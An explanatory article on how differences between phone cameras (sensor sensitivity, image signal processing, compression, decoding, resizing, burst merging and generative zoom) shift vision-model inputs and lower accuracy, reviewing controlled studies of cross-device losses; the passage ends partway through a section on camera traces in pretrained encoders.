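# Whether vision models trained on a few phone models work across all consumer devices

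## Why two phones give a model different pixels

A vision model is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns information about it, such as a label, a box around an object or a measurement. Developers train the model on pictures paired with the right answers, then release it, often inside a phone app, to people whose cameras took none of those pictures. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Device shift* is distribution shift caused by the capturing device's lens, sensor, processing software or file format. *HeteroSwitch* (Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024), a study of training spread over many people's phones, calls this "system-induced data heterogeneity" and treats each type of device as a domain, meaning a source of data with its own statistics.

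Device shift is easy to overlook because a mug looks like the same mug in either phone's picture. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice with one Samsung Galaxy S10, about a second apart, without touching the phone. The two pictures look the same to a person, but MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Pixels therefore vary even between shots from the same phone, and changing phones adds to that variation.

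Most of the steps between light entering a phone's camera and an array of numbers entering the model happen in the *image signal processor* (ISP), the hardware and software that turn sensor readings into a viewable picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Google and York University, describes the usual stages. Their order varies somewhat between designs, and many of the routines are proprietary. Two makers can buy the same ISP hardware and tune it to give their photographs quite different looks.

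### Lens and sensor

Light from the card passes through the lens first. Phone lenses are small and mostly have a fixed aperture and a limited focal length, so makers often fit several cameras side by side (wide, main, zoom). Less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the middle. The ISP corrects this with a mask that the maker calibrates in advance and the ISP adjusts slightly for each frame. The fall-off, the mask and any error left in the corners all differ between phones.

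The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electrical charge. Delbracio and colleagues estimate that a phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, about a fortieth of the area of the 36 by 24 millimetre sensors in many professional cameras. Such a small sensor collects little light, so the phone multiplies the reading by a gain (the ISO setting), which amplifies the noise along with the signal. In a dim kitchen, a phone with a smaller sensor or lens starts from a noisier picture, and the noise carries into every later stage of processing.

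A sensor outputs a small positive value, the black level, even in total darkness. The ISP subtracts it and then replaces the output of defective photodiodes with values estimated from their neighbours. The map of defects comes from the factory, so two units of the same phone presumably differ a little at this step.

Photodiodes measure only the amount of light, so manufacturers cover each one with a red, green or blue filter to capture colour. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, which has twice as many green filters as red or blue ones. The *raw image* consists of these readings before most of the ISP's processing.

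### How a sensor forms a colour

Three things multiply together to give a colour reading: the light falling on the object, the fraction of it that the object reflects, and the sensor's sensitivity. All three depend on wavelength, and the reading is the sum over wavelengths:

$$C_k = \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,q_k(\lambda), \qquad k \in \{R, G, B\}$$

Here $E(\lambda)$ is the illumination, $S(\lambda)$ the object's reflectance and $q_k(\lambda)$ the spectral sensitivity of channel $k$, which depends largely on the colour filter. The kitchen lamp determines $E$ and the card determines $S$. Only $q_k$ depends on the phone, so a phone with different sensitivity curves gets different sums from the same light.

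If one sensor's red curve were twice the other's, halving its red readings would remove the difference. Scaling can fail when the curves differ in shape, as in this invented example with just two wavelength bands, orange and deep red. One surface reflects light of strength 0.4 in the orange band and 0.2 in the deep red, and another reflects 0.2 and 0.6. Sensor A's red channel has sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 in those bands, so its readings are 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the first surface and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for the second. Sensor B's red channel has sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, so its readings are 0.4 and 0.7. Sensor A's two readings are equal, so multiplying them by a constant cannot recover the difference that sensor B's red channel records.

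Real phones differ much less than that. In *Measurement and Estimation of Spectral Sensitivity Functions for Mobile Phone Cameras*, Tominaga, Nishi and Ohtera (2021) measured how each channel of 20 phone cameras responded to narrow bands of light, in steps of 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. Makers do not usually publish these sensitivity curves. The shapes of the curves varied less than those of professional cameras in an earlier database, and the six iPhones showed no significant difference from the 14 Android phones. By the researchers' calculation, one average curve per channel accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the calculation as described does not subtract the mean first, and any set of curves with a common hump would score high on it.

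Even small differences in the curves change the raw values a sensor records. Zhao, Afifi and Brown (2025), in *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences*, plotted the raw values of a standard colour chart for four Samsung cameras: the wide camera of the Galaxy S24 Ultra and the wide, telephoto and super-telephoto cameras of the S25 Ultra. Under identical light, the four gave different raw values for the same patches. Device shift at the sensor can therefore occur between phones of the same brand, and even within one phone when the user switches to the zoom lens.

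### Inside the image signal processor

The raw image has one colour value per pixel, and a viewable picture needs three. *Demosaicing* estimates the missing two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. A good algorithm avoids averaging across edges, and each maker decides how its algorithm finds them. Many demosaicing routines also clip highlights, sharpen and remove some noise. Differences in these choices most affect fine detail, such as the weave of a cloth or the border of a small spot.

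Noise reduction then smooths the random variation that the sensor's gain has amplified. It can leave speckle if it is too weak, or remove detail along with the noise if it is too strong. The routines usually adjust for gain and exposure, and ISP suppliers let phone makers tune them as they prefer, before the colour stages, after them, or both. Two phones can therefore produce similar images in daylight but different ones indoors.

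*White balance* scales the red, green and blue channels so that grey objects look grey under the current light. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that phone A's sensor records a grey card as (0.30, 0.50, 0.40) in red, green and blue. With green fixed, the gains that make the card neutral at (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) are 0.50/0.30 = 1.67 for red, 1 for green and 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 for blue. Under the same lamp, phone B's sensor records the card as (0.35, 0.50, 0.33), so it needs gains of about 1.43, 1 and 1.52. Phone A's gains would turn phone B's reading into (0.58, 0.50, 0.41), which has too much red and too little blue, and would give everything in the photo a warm cast.

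Phone B will compute its own gains, and if it computes them well the cast disappears from the card. But in ordinary use there is no grey card, so the phone has to estimate the colour of the light from the scene. The oldest method is to assume that the world averages out to grey and take the picture's mean colour as the colour of the light. *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (Afifi, Barron and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method transfers well between two sensors whose responses differ only by a scale factor, a condition that real pairs rarely meet. Learned estimators do better on the camera that supplied their training data and worse on others, because they learn the range of light colours as that camera's sensor records them. Retraining one for a new camera takes hundreds or thousands of pictures, each with a colour chart in the scene.

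Phone makers also don't always want grey to look neutral. Zhao and colleagues, who work for Samsung, write that manufacturers frequently bias the white balance away from neutral, for aesthetic reasons or to keep a brand's tonal style; fully correcting a strongly coloured light can look unnatural to people. Two brands could therefore render the same grey differently even if both estimated the light's colour perfectly.

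After white balance the colours remain in the sensor's own terms, and the ISP converts them to a standard colour space. Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, write the two steps together as

$$\mathbf{I}_{\text{standard}} = \mathbf{M}\,(\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{I}_{\text{raw}})$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ holds the white-balance gains on its diagonal and $\mathbf{M}$ is a three-by-three matrix that mixes the channels. The ISP interpolates $\mathbf{M}$ from matrices calibrated for that camera, and it uses the gains to do so, so a poor guess about the lamp spoils the colour conversion as well.

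A three-by-three matrix could convert a phone's colours exactly if the sensor's sensitivity curves were linear combinations of the curves that describe human colour vision (the Luther condition), but Tominaga and colleagues found that the phones in their set did not fully satisfy it. *The Photometric Testing of High-Resolution Digital Cameras from Smartphones*, a pilot study of three phones, reports mismatches with the eye's response of more than 30 per cent in every channel, and over 130 per cent in one phone's blue channel. These figures do not measure how much the phones differ from one another, but they suggest that each phone keeps colour errors of its own after conversion.

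After the stages meant to make colours accurate, the ISP deliberately changes them using a lookup table that maps each colour to a more pleasing one, sometimes with separate treatment for skin. Specialists whom Delbracio and colleagues call "golden eye" experts build this table. Makers may sell the same camera with different tables in different regions, and cameras for Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid colours than those for Europe and North America. A team that buys all its test phones in one country could miss these differences.

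*Tone mapping* converts measured brightness into displayed brightness. It is partly a necessity, since a sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels or more and the final picture often has only 256 per channel, and partly a matter of style, since a steeper curve gives more contrast. The pipeline in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* uses the curve

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{a}}{x^{a} + \bigl(c\,(1-x)\bigr)^{b}}$$

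for a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal to 1, nothing changes and a dark pixel of 0.20 stays at 0.20. Lower $c$ to 0.5 and the same pixel rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40) = 0.33. That is one parameter out of three. Current ISPs also apply *local* tone mapping, with parameters that vary across the picture, so that the card's final brightness depends on whether it lies next to a bright window or a dark wall. Sharpening steepens the edges, again by an amount that the maker chooses, and it can exaggerate whatever noise the earlier stages left behind.

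Most of these stages exist to please a human viewer, so no maker has a particular reason to match a competitor's pixels. Experiments show that some stages reduce a model's accuracy much more than others.

### From the file to the model's input

The phone now compresses the picture and saves it. In Cidon and colleagues' experiments, the Samsung phone saved JPEG files and the iPhone saved HEIF, a newer format. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) explains that JPEG describes small blocks of the picture as sums of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones roughly or not at all. Phones also differ in how heavily they compress.

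The phone's software or hardware then has to decode the file back into pixels, and the result depends on the decoder. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training systems and deployed ones, lists Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, three common software libraries, as giving different pixel values for the same JPEG file. Some libraries use a faster, less exact version of the reverse transform, and small implementation errors add to the differences. Many hardware decoders work in a compact format that separates brightness from colour, and converting from that format to red, green and blue gives slightly different values from direct decoding. Cidon and colleagues found the same problem when they tested whether a phone's processor or operating system changes a model's predictions. They loaded identical JPEG files onto five phones, and the Huawei and the Xiaomi decoded them to different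 pixels from the other three. When they used PNG files, which compress without loss, the difference in the model's predictions disappeared.

Resizing comes last, and is needed because a model takes a fixed input, often 224 by 224 pixels, while a phone photo has millions. Shrinking the photo requires values at positions between the original pixels. Halfway between a pixel of 100 and a pixel of 200, nearest-neighbour resizing uses one of the two values, while bilinear resizing gives 150. *SysNoise* compares 11 resizing methods from two libraries, and even methods with the same name can differ between libraries.

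The app's developer controls decoding and resizing, unlike earlier steps such as demosaicing, which another company implements. A team can therefore use the same decoder and resizing routine for training and for release.

### Several exposures, and details no sensor recorded

Most modern phones take a burst of frames and merge them into one picture. The phone may begin storing frames in a loop as soon as the camera app opens. When the user presses the button, it picks a base frame close to that moment, aligns the others to it and combines them. HDR+, which Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames, deliberately underexposed so that bright areas keep their detail. In a still scene, averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of frames, so eight frames reduce it by a factor of about 2.8.

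Something in a kitchen is usually moving, so HDR+ merges frames tile by tile. The software blends in an aligned tile if it differs from the base frame by no more than noise would explain, and otherwise relies more on the base frame. A moving hand above the grey card may therefore come from one noisy exposure, while the card comes from eight. The noise then varies across the merged picture, and a denoiser has to even it out. Phones differ in the number of frames, the exposures and the merging rule. Delbracio and colleagues note that some use a single exposure in good light.

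Some features go beyond merging and can produce a picture of a scene that never existed at any one moment. Pixel 10 phones offer one called Auto Best Take. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, it analyses up to 150 frames of a group and, if no single frame shows everyone looking good, blends frames into a picture that does.

Processing goes further at long zoom, where the Pixel 10 Pro runs a diffusion model (a generative network that builds an image by removing noise) on the phone to fill in detail the lens could not resolve. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, updated in March 2026, describes details "that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own". The newer Pixel 11 Pro uses burst merging up to 30x magnification and generative reconstruction from there to 120x, according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear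 Photos From Far Away*.

The reconstruction can go wrong. In early samples from the Pixel 10 Pro, the technology news site Android Authority found a 100x picture of a passenger jet with super-thin wings and an engine that was not attached to one of them. A bird-identification model given such a picture would classify the bird partly from feathers that another network had generated. Most photographs that people submit to a vision model are presumably not taken at 100x, so this is a narrow case for now. Unlike with a colour cast, though, no adjustment of the finished picture will recover what was really there.

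### One phone model is not one camera

The makers' documentation shows that the way a phone turns light into pixels can vary within a single phone model, such as the Pixel 10 Pro or Galaxy S10, so testing each model once is not enough.

Processing depends on the scene. Android Developers' *Camera extensions* describes an Auto mode that switches to Night in low light and applies Face Retouch or Bokeh (an artificially blurred background) to portraits. The phone maker's software determines exactly what triggers the switch. Google also told Android Authority that the Pixel's diffusion zoom isn't applied to people, so a person and the tree beside them can go through different processing in one picture. Retouching that smooths skin texture can affect the results of a model that examines skin.

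Image processing also depends on the app. Apple lets developers choose how an iPhone weighs speed against quality, and its sample code does this in one line. In a session on high-resolution capture, Apple explains that a "speed" capture gets the least processing and a "quality" capture takes the longest. Training photos taken with the phone's own camera app can therefore differ from photos taken by a product that captures for speed, even on the same handset.

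On Android, the same app may get different image processing on different phones, such as a night mode on one and an ordinary exposure on another. According to the Android Open Source Project, the phone maker's processing library is on the phone, and CameraX, Google's standard camera toolkit for developers, loads it at run time. The library is optional, so apps still work on phones that lack it. Android Authority reports that availability of the five standard extensions varies widely by device and brand.

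Software updates can also change how a phone processes photos. Apple has told developers that it has been "continuously evolving" its photo algorithms, and it lists multi-image techniques such as Smart HDR and Deep Fusion among the additions. Android Authority reports that Android 17 lets phone makers offer apps further extensions of their own, including what Google calls "cutting-edge AI-driven enhancements". Makers still have to supply these extensions and developers have to adopt them, so they will reach some phones and apps before others. Hardware may also vary within a single phone model. Cidon and colleagues cite press reports that some vendors have put different ISPs into phones of the same model.

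A careful team would therefore record the lens, app, capture mode and software version along with the phone model. Few teams will be able to test every combination, but a result for "the Galaxy S10" comes from one combination, and a software update can make it out of date.

### What device shift does to an accuracy figure

Developers usually report a single accuracy for a model, and that number depends on which phones took the test photographs. Let $A_d$ be the model's accuracy on photographs from device $d$, and $w_d$ the share of users who own that device. The accuracy that users get as a group is

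$$A_{\text{deployed}} = \sum_d w_d\,A_d$$

Accuracy on a test set follows the same formula, weighted by the test set's own mix of devices. In the illustration below, which again uses invented numbers, the model and its accuracy on each phone stay the same.

| Phone | Accuracy | Share of test photographs | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 88% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 0% | 20% |
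| **Weighted accuracy** | | **91.6%** | **86.4%** |

Accuracy on the test set is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 88 = 91.6 per cent. Accuracy for users is 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 88 + 0.2 × 70 = 86.4 per cent. The error rate therefore rises by more than half, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent, and is 30 per cent for owners of phone C.

Phone C has zero weight in the test set, so its accuracy has no effect on the test result. If the model were only 7 per cent accurate on phone C, the test set would still show 91.6 per cent, while the users' figure would fall to 73.8 per cent. A team that has measured A and B and knows that a fifth of its users own C still can't calculate the users' figure. Phones A and B contribute 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 88 = 72.4 points, and C could add anywhere from 0 to 20, so the true figure lies between 72.4 and 92.4 per cent. More photographs from phone A would make the 92 per cent estimate more precise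 but would not narrow that range.

The weights should be shares of photographs, and shares of users work only if the owners of each phone use the app about equally often. The formula also doesn't identify causes. If the owners of phone C mostly take their pictures indoors at night, its 70 per cent reflects their lighting as well as their camera, and a team that blames the whole shortfall on the phone will look for the wrong remedy.

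## Accuracy lost in controlled experiments

To separate the effect of a phone from the effect of its owner's habits, researchers use *paired capture*: they photograph the same object under the same conditions with several devices. Any differences in the vision model's predictions then come from the devices or from small variations between shots.

Two research groups have run controlled experiments with ordinary phones. In one, changing the phone lowered a classifier's accuracy by up to 50.7 per cent. In the other, accuracy stayed between 59 and 64 per cent on every phone. Differences in how each group trained its model and what it counted explain most of the apparent contradiction.

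### Training on one phone and testing on the others

Kim and colleagues chose nine phones: a high-end, a mid-range and a low-end model from each of Samsung, LG and Google, with release dates at least two years apart. They put each phone on a tripod in a dark room and photographed pictures shown on a monitor. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled web photographs, and covered 12 classes, including Chihuahua, ambulance, French loaf and barber chair. For each picture, they kept both the raw image and the version from the phone's camera app.

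Kim and colleagues then trained a classifier on one phone's photos and tested it on photos from all nine. The training was federated, meaning that many simulated phones each trained a copy of the classifier on their own pictures and a server averaged the results. In these runs, all the simulated phones were the same model. The researchers report that accuracy was lower on the test phone than on the training phone in all 72 pairings of two different phones. The smallest fall was 1.0 per cent, the largest 50.7 and the average 19.4.

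| Training phone | Test phone | Loss | Loss with the two phones swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | Pixel 5 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| LG Velvet | Galaxy S9 | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| LG G7 | Pixel 5 | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Nexus 5X | Galaxy S22 | 43.0% | 25.9% |
| Galaxy S9 | Galaxy S22 | 50.7% | 21.9% |

The size of the loss depends on which phone the model was trained on. A model trained on the Galaxy S9 loses half its score on the S22, while a model trained on the S22 loses about a fifth on the S9. Kim and colleagues attribute the G7 and Pixel 5 figures to very different sensors and processing, which explains why there is a loss but not why it is larger in one direction. One possible explanation is that a classifier comes to depend on whatever helps on its training phone. If that phone's pictures have crisp texture, the classifier may use the texture and then fail on softer pictures, whereas a classifier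 trained on soft pictures never depended on texture. The experiment doesn't test this. Part of the asymmetry may also be arithmetic, since models start with different accuracies on their training phones, and a model that starts with a low accuracy has less to lose.

Brand is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses on another phone. The published losses average 20.1 per cent between phones of the same maker and 19.2 per cent between phones of different makers. Price tier is a slightly better predictor, with average losses of 17.5 per cent within a tier and 20.0 per cent across tiers. Models trained on each of the other eight phones lost an average of 33.6 per cent on the Galaxy S22. Without those eight results, the overall average loss drops from 19.4 to 17.6 per cent.

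Kim and colleagues don't say whether the 50.7 per cent loss is relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere they use relative figures. Their own remedy, which randomly alters colour and tone during training, raised *worst-device accuracy* (the lowest accuracy on any tested device) from 61.17 to 64.71 per cent. They call this a 5.8 per cent improvement, which is the 3.54-point gain divided by 61.17. If the losses in the matrix are also relative, a model with a home accuracy of 70 per cent would fall to 34.5 per cent in the worst pairing and 56.4 per cent in an average one. If they are in points, it would fall to 19.3 and 50.6 per cent. Relative losses seem more likely, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

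The paper also doesn't report whether the model was trained on other images before the phone photos. The scores suggest that it wasn't. In a later comparison using photos from all the phones, the small network MobileNetV3 averaged 64 per cent with the standard training method. Another small network, SqueezeNet, scored 8.33 per cent, which is what guessing among 12 classes would give. A network already trained on ImageNet would have been trained on all 12 classes and should score much higher than 64 per cent. So the matrix probably describes models that had never been trained on pictures from any other camera. That is an extreme case, and most product teams would start from a network with some general training.

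### Colour and tone matter most

To find out which processing stages cause the losses, Kim and colleagues built their own ISP in software. They ran the raw images through six stages (noise reduction, demosaicing, white balance, conversion to a standard colour space, tone mapping and compression) and trained a model on the processed images. They then changed one stage at a time for the test images, either omitting it or using a different algorithm. For example, the white balance algorithm used for training treats the average colour of the scene as grey, while the replacement treats the brightest patch as white. For compression, they lowered JPEG quality from 85 to 50. Demosaicing can't be omitted, so they tried two other methods.

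Changes to colour and tone reduced accuracy the most. Leaving out white balance lowered it by 56.0 per cent, and leaving out tone mapping lowered it by 49.2 per cent. The model depended heavily on both stages, but these figures overstate the loss between real phones, because a phone's camera app does not normally skip white balance. Two makers' versions of white balance will differ from each other much less than either differs from having none.

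In a side experiment with a similar result, Kim and colleagues created ten artificial "devices" from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, by changing only contrast, brightness, saturation and hue. A simple network averaged 38.3 per cent accuracy across the ten, with a variance of 213, or a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Differences in colour and tone alone can therefore make accuracy vary widely. But the researchers chose the strength of the changes, so the experiment gives little indication of how much accuracy varies among phones on sale.

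### Training on a mixture of phones

A team with a few phones is better off than the matrix suggests. The gaps shrank when Kim and colleagues trained one model on all nine phones, in proportions that roughly followed market share. The Galaxy S6 and S9 supplied 38 and 27 per cent of the simulated phones, and the Pixel 5 supplied 1 per cent. Accuracy on the seven less common phones was 3.2 to 16.9 per cent lower than on those two Galaxy models. The matrix uses a different baseline, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but no phone's accuracy loss came close to those in the worst single-phone pairings.

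Accuracy was again lowest on the Galaxy S22, even though it supplied 12 per cent of the training data, the third-largest share. Its owners would have got worse results than owners of the Pixel 5, which supplied 1 per cent. Accuracy on a phone therefore can't be inferred from its share of the training data and has to be measured directly.

A *leave-one-device-out test* means training on all devices but one and testing on the one left out. As expected, accuracy on the Galaxy S9's photos fell when that phone was left out. But accuracy on photos from the Galaxy S6, Nexus 5X and LG G4 tended to rise when the phone being tested was left out. Kim and colleagues point out that these older phones have lower resolution and simpler processing. Perhaps their photos add little that a model can't learn from sharper ones, and leaving them out gives the better photos more weight. With 12 classes and nine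 phones, some of the rise could also be chance variation between training runs. A phone's absence from the training data is a reason to test the model on that phone, but doesn't by itself show that the model will fail there.

The same researchers also tried FLAIR, a collection of photos that real users took with more than a thousand device types. With standard training, the model's average precision (a score out of 100 for how well it ranks the correct labels) was 47.7, and the variance across device types was 266. If that is in squared points, the standard deviation is about 16 points. This large spread can't be read as the effect of the devices, because nobody controlled what the users photographed, and a rare phone with few pictures will have an erratic score whatever its camera.

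### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Cidon and colleagues also photographed a screen in a darkened room, but for their main measurement they used a MobileNetV2 already trained on ImageNet and did not train it further. The five phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 Lifestyle and a Motorola Moto G5. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones took 68,125 photographs in all. The researchers checked the answers by hand and accepted overlapping labels, so "red wine" counted as correct for a bottle of red wine.

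Accuracy ranged from 59 to 64 per cent. Judged by that alone, the choice of phone hardly mattered. But the phones weren't getting the same pictures right. To capture this, Cidon and colleagues defined *instability* as the share of objects that a model classifies correctly from at least one device's photo and wrongly from another's. The version they published in 2021 gives the formula, here in slightly tidier notation:

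$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\exists\, i,j \in P:\ \hat{y}_i(x) = y(x)\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_j(x) \neq y(x)\,\bigr]$$

$X$ is the set of objects, $P$ the set of phones, $y(x)$ the right label for object $x$, and $\hat{y}_i(x)$ the model's answer from phone $i$'s photo. The bracket equals 1 when the model is right on at least one phone's photo of the object and wrong on another's, and 0 otherwise. An object the model gets wrong on every phone's photo counts as stable, even when the wrong answers differ, because Cidon and colleagues saw no good way to rank one error above another. A model that is always wrong would have an instability of zero, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy.

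Suppose that phones A and B each get 60 of 100 objects right (invented numbers again), so accuracy is 60 per cent on both. If they get the same 60 right, instability is zero. If they have only 52 in common, each phone gets eight right that the other misses, and instability is 16 per cent.

The measured instability was 14 to 17 per cent of all pictures, including those that no phone got right, and it was higher for some classes than others. If instability was 15 per cent and average accuracy was 61 per cent, all five phones must have been right on between 49 and 58 per cent of the pictures. So among the pictures that at least one phone got right, at least one other phone was wrong on between a fifth and a quarter.

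Cidon and colleagues also found instability between repeated photos from the same phone, though much less than between phones, so device shift does not explain all of it. The model tended to have low confidence on unstable pictures, and its confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Most of these pictures were presumably borderline cases, where any small disturbance could change the answer. For a noticeable minority, though, the model had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

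### Compression, processing and decoding

The same group then tried to separate the causes. To test compression and processing, they took raw files from the Samsung and the iPhone, the only two of the five phones that could save them, and varied one factor at a time in software.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
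| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Raw converter (ImageMagick, Photoshop) | 2 | 49.96–54.75% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not given | 0.64% |

Compression changed whether the model was right on 7.6 per cent of the pictures, but it barely changed average accuracy because about as many borderline pictures switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The most heavily compressed JPEGs scored highest, by half a point.

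These instabilities can't be added together, and comparisons between them must account for the number of versions tested. Each extra version is another chance for a disagreement, so adding versions can only raise instability or leave it unchanged. This makes the 14.11 per cent from two versions of processing more striking than the 9.66 per cent from four file formats. Processing was also the only software change that affected accuracy much, by nearly five points. However, Cidon and colleagues had no access to the phones' own ISPs, so they used Photoshop and ImageMagick as stand-ins. Two phone ISPs might differ more or less than these two programs do.

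The processor made almost no difference. The 0.64 per cent comes from the JPEG decoding mismatch on the Huawei and Xiaomi phones.

Decoding can reduce accuracy by more than that when the decoder used after release differs from the one used in training. *SysNoise* trained more than 20 networks on ImageNet with one decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, and then tested them with other common ones. ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network, lost 0.98 percentage points from an accuracy of 76.39 per cent. The standard MobileNetV2 lost 1.39 points, and Swin-Base, a larger and newer design, lost 0.11. For most networks the average loss and the worst loss were nearly identical, so the loss came from switching away from the training decoder and hardly depended on which decoder replaced it.

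Losses from changing the resizing method varied more. Across the other resizing methods, ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst, MobileNetV2 lost 1.48 and 2.43, and MCUNet, a network small enough for a microcontroller, lost 4.02 and 9.31. In a separate *SysNoise* run, a ResNet-50 trained with bilinear resizing scored 76.57 per cent with the same resizing and 72.17 per cent with nearest-neighbour. The order of the effects changed on object detection, where a different decoder barely affected accuracy but a different resizing method lowered one detector's accuracy score by up to 3.15 points. Losses of a point or two are small compared with those Kim and colleagues found, but they are entirely avoidable.

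### Why the phone experiments disagree

The widest gap in accuracy between Cidon and colleagues' phones was five points, or about 8 per cent of the best score. The average loss in Kim and colleagues' matrix was more than twice that. The most likely explanation is the training data. ImageNet's pictures come from the web and were taken with many different cameras, then edited and compressed in different ways, so a network trained on them has been exposed to a wide range of white balances and tone curves. The single-phone models were each trained on one camera's colours and sharpness. The gaps were also smaller when Kim and colleagues trained on a mixture of nine phones, which is consistent with this explanation. However, comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of training data, because they also used different networks, phones and classes.

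The two groups also measured different things. Errors on different objects can cancel out in a comparison of average accuracy, but instability counts every object that the model gets right with one phone and wrong with another. A large gap in accuracy does imply high instability. If a model is right on 70 of 100 objects with one phone and 35 with another, at least 35 of the objects must be unstable. Kim and colleagues didn't measure instability, but it must have been high in their worst pairings. When two phones have equal accuracy, though, instability can be high or zero.

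The range of 59 to 64 per cent also compares the phones only with one another, so it would not show a loss that affected all five equally, such as any caused by photographing a screen instead of a bottle.

Results for raw images are also mixed. When Kim and colleagues trained on one phone's raw images and tested on another's, the average accuracy loss per test phone was between 31.7 and 56.4 per cent, compared with 13.3 to 33.6 per cent for the camera apps' finished photos. Cidon and colleagues found that starting from raw files reduced instability between the Samsung and the iPhone by 11.5 per cent. They call the reduction slight, so this must be a relative figure. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

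"Raw" meant something different in each experiment. Kim and colleagues gave their model sensor readings that had not passed through the ISP, so no white balance or colour conversion had reduced the differences between phones. Cidon and colleagues used ImageMagick to convert both phones' raw files into finished pictures before giving them to their model. The results suggest that a shared pipeline helps a little, but that having no pipeline hurts a lot. A phone's ISP gives pictures the look its maker prefers, but it also removes much of the difference between sensors.

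Processing done by the phones before they saved their raw files may also have limited the benefit of the shared converter. Cidon and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how much of this processing a phone has done.

### What a screen leaves out

Both groups photographed a monitor, which makes paired capture easy but removes one source of difference between phones. A monitor makes every colour from three lights, its red, green and blue primaries. Let their spectra be $P_R$, $P_G$ and $P_B$, and their strengths at some point on the screen $r$, $g$ and $b$. In a dark room, the sensor's reading in channel $k$ is then

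$$C_k = r\sum_\lambda P_R(\lambda)\,q_k(\lambda) + g\sum_\lambda P_G(\lambda)\,q_k(\lambda) + b\sum_\lambda P_B(\lambda)\,q_k(\lambda)$$

For a given phone and monitor, the three sums are constants. Each phone's readings are therefore a fixed three-by-three matrix times $(r, g, b)$, and another fixed matrix converts one phone's readings exactly into the other's. Such a matrix may not exist for real surfaces. The two surfaces in the earlier example gave the same readings on sensor A but different readings on sensor B, which cannot happen with two colors on a screen. The experiments therefore do not measure the part of the sensor difference that no matrix can correct. That part may be small, since Tominaga and colleagues found that the sensitivity curves of 20 phones were similar.

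Screens may also exaggerate some differences. A monitor's pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce wavy patterns (moiré), which vary with the phone's resolution and lens. A bright rectangle in a dark room is an unusual scene for automatic exposure and white balance. A flat picture has no real depth for a portrait mode to use, so some everyday processing may never run. It's hard to say whether these effects together make the published losses too large or too small.

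The two experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions, with only 17 classes between them. The newest of the 14 phones, the Galaxy S22, dates from 2022, and none has the generative zoom of recent Pixels. The networks are small designs from 2018 and 2019. In the *SysNoise* tests, larger networks of the same family mostly lost less accuracy when the decoder or resizing method changed, which gives some reason to expect smaller losses from a bigger model. But when the researchers passed images through the compact colour format that many hardware decoders use, ResNet-50 lost 0.09 points and the larger, newer Swin-Base lost 0.97.

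### Camera traces in large encoders

Many teams now build on a *pretrained encoder*, a network trained on a large general image collection and reused to turn each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. The team leaves the encoder as it is and trains a small classifier on the vectors. An encoder trained on millions of varied pictures can still be sensitive to the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders and found that many are. Some had learned from labelled pictures, some from pictures alone, and others, including CLIP and SigLIP, from matching pictures with captions.

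For one test the researchers collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 photos from the sharing site Flickr, together with their Exif metadata, the data in an image file that often records the device's make and model and the exposure settings. They then trained a simple linear classifier to name the camera's maker from the feature vector. Subject matter could give the answer away, since people may use one brand more for birds and another more for parties. So the researchers blanked out the central 95 per cent of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising ImageNet's classes, and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test photos. (The figures here come from the version revised after the ICCV 2025 conference, which changed how the masking works.)

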